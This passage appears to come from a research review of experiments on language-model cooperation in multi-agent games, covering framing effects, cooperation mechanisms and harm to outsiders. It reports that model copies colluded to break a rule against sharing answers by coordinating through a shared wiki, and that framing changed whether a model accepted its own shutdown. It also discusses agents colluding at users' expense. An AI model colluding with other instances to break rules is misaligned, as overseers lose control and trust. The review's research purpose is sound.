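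These rates also come from ten-round games. Gemini 3 Flash, whose rate here was 56.8 per cent, almost always defected in CoopEval's one-shot games, where it was prompted to maximise its own points.

### Models released since mid-2026

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and five open models in two games with hidden rules. One game resembles the apple harvest above, but the agents have to discover how an apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and how fast it regrows. Teams of five copies of the same model played five times on the same map. They kept notes between attempts but could not talk to each other.

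In the harvesting game, every team eventually exhausted the apples, and only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol clearly did better than a program that ate as fast as it could. In the other game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. When Guo and colleagues mixed the models, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean for everyone, though this lowered its own score. One cooperative agent could not save the apples in the harvesting game, because its restraint just left more for the others to eat. Each model played only three sampled sets of rules.

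In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game whose incentives they could vary precisely. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps an expected 40 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 20 only if *p* is above one half. When *p* is zero, contributing benefits nobody.

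The table shows average contributions. The first column uses the standard prompt, which includes no objective for the player. The other columns use a version with the statement that only the player's own final payoff matters.

| Model | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
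| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect. Stating the objective stopped most of this waste, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed at 10 per cent risk, but it cannot explain the contributions at zero risk.

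Contributing an equal share works well when all the agents are copies of the same model, but badly in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had contributed nothing extra to cover the shortfall.

The hold-up study in the previous section also used recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of the other evidence comes from older models. CoopEval's ranking of mechanisms, the public gossip experiment and most of the punishment experiments are based on models from 2025 or earlier, and the original fishery results are based on models from 2024 or earlier.

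### Whether the cue matters

If a model cooperates when it has nothing to gain, something other than the incentive must be prompting it, and that can be a single word. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed models in a simulated economy where each earns credits for completing tasks, pays 10 credits per round for upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether it would accept its own shutdown so that another instance could receive 10,000 extra credits. It often agreed when they called the other instance its "continuation" and almost never when they called it a "fork", even though the descriptions were otherwise identical.

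Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, and its generosity changed little when it was told that future partners would see its choices. Sol gave away more credits when its choices were public. Two models can therefore look equally cooperative in one test but respond differently to a reputation system. Perrault and Wilder caution that changes in framing can alter current models' behaviour dramatically, so their results may not carry over to other settings.

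Kundu and colleagues used random similarity scores as a control, to check whether models respond to information or merely to its presence. The random scores led Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to cooperate. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B largely ignored them, though even these models sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100 per cent. In a separate test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. People can behave similarly. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

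Without the random scores, Gemini's results would have looked like a reasoned response to evidence about its partner. Every cooperation mechanism carries the same risk, because it adds words such as "contract" or "reputation" to the prompt as well as changing the incentives. A control should keep the words and remove the incentive, and the agents must know that it is gone:

| Variant | Possible control |
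|---|---|
| Repetition | Show earlier rounds, but state that no more will follow |
| Punishment | Let players assign punishment points that remove nothing |
| Reputation | Show records, but state that they belong to randomly chosen agents and that nobody will see this choice |
| Delegation mediator | Have it cooperate for anyone who delegates, even alone |
| Contract | Pay the same amount for cooperating and defecting |

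Defecting is again the best choice for a self-interested player in all of these versions, so the mechanism's incentives cannot explain any cooperation that remains. Researchers should subtract that cooperation before crediting the mechanism.

*GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 high-stakes stories built on six two-player games, and it adds mechanisms by changing the prompt. A trusted mediator that only recommends actions raised the share of choices that maximised the players' combined payoff by 31 percentage points, while binding commitments raised it by 3. This is roughly the reverse of what CoopEval's results would suggest. In a coordination game, a recommendation helps because it indicates what the other player will do, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate, so any gain there may reflect obedience to a trusted adviser.

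Some mechanisms did harm. In the game of chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome is a collision, where neither does. When each model read in its prompt that the other would give way, often neither did. Collisions rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with commitments.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

In one of *GT-HarmBench*'s prisoner's dilemmas, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. Each gains an advantage by accelerating alone, but both are better off if both accept limits than if both accelerate. Cooperation also protects people who have no say in the decision. The 15 models chose the action that was best for the two players 61 per cent of the time across all six games, and 47 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas.

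The same payoffs could describe two shops that agree to keep prices high. Each would gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do. Cooperation here means forming a cartel, and customers pay higher prices as a result. *GT-HarmBench* measures welfare by adding up the two players' payoffs, so a cartel with these payoffs would count as a success.

CoopEval has the same limitation, since its theorem covers any outcome that all the players prefer to a Nash equilibrium, regardless of how it affects anyone else. Tewolde warns that agents may collude at others' expense and says that evaluators need to ask who benefits and who is harmed. Kundu and colleagues raise the same concern about similarity scores, since agents that cooperate because they are alike may work together against users.

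Experiments have already produced collusion of this kind. *More than Independent* (2026) gave copies of a model a shared wiki and an explicit rule against sharing answers. The copies broke the rule together, more often as their number grew. They used the wording of the question as the page title, so they could find one another's pages without prior agreement. The experiment used a single controlled game and does not show how often this happens in practice. Perrault and Wilder also refer to incidents in which OpenAI models worked together during training, often in ways that reduced an individual instance's chance of success.

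A test could measure harm to outsiders by adding one who makes no decisions but has a score. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brings the two players 4 points in total and mutual defection brings them 2. If the outsider loses 3 points when both players cooperate, the total for all three is 1 point, less than the 2 from mutual defection. In a matching version, the outsider would gain 3 points instead. The players' payoffs are the same in both versions, so any difference in their behaviour must come from the effect on the outsider.

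Researchers should report the outsider's score separately so that a large gain for the players does not hide a loss to the outsider. They should also vary the objective, since an agent has a reason to treat the two versions differently if it is told to avoid harming others, but not if it is told to maximise its own points.

The same design could compare mechanisms. An ordinary contract would enforce the harmful agreement as reliably as the helpful one. If the contract also needed the outsider's signature, a self-interested outsider would refuse the harmful agreement and sign the helpful one.

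### Why researchers still use simple games

Such a test is easy to build because a simple game's payoffs are known exactly. Huynh and colleagues could prove that contributing was wasteful when the risk was zero, and find the best reply to a fixed set of partners by checking every possible sequence of moves. The models played only 186 of 1,000 games against such partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best reply was the equal share that most models tended to contribute anyway.

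When a scenario describes a strike or an alliance in ordinary language, a model's choices don't show why it cooperated or defected. A low score in the Concordia contest could come from selfishness, clumsy persuasion or a garbled reply. A model may accept limits on weapons to protect civilians, whom the payoffs don't count, or because it misjudged what its own side stood to gain.

Using both kinds of test on the same payoffs avoids some of this uncertainty. *GT-HarmBench* removed the stories from its 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers. The models then chose defection, the equilibrium action, about 91 per cent of the time. Much of the cooperation in the full scenarios therefore depended on the stories.
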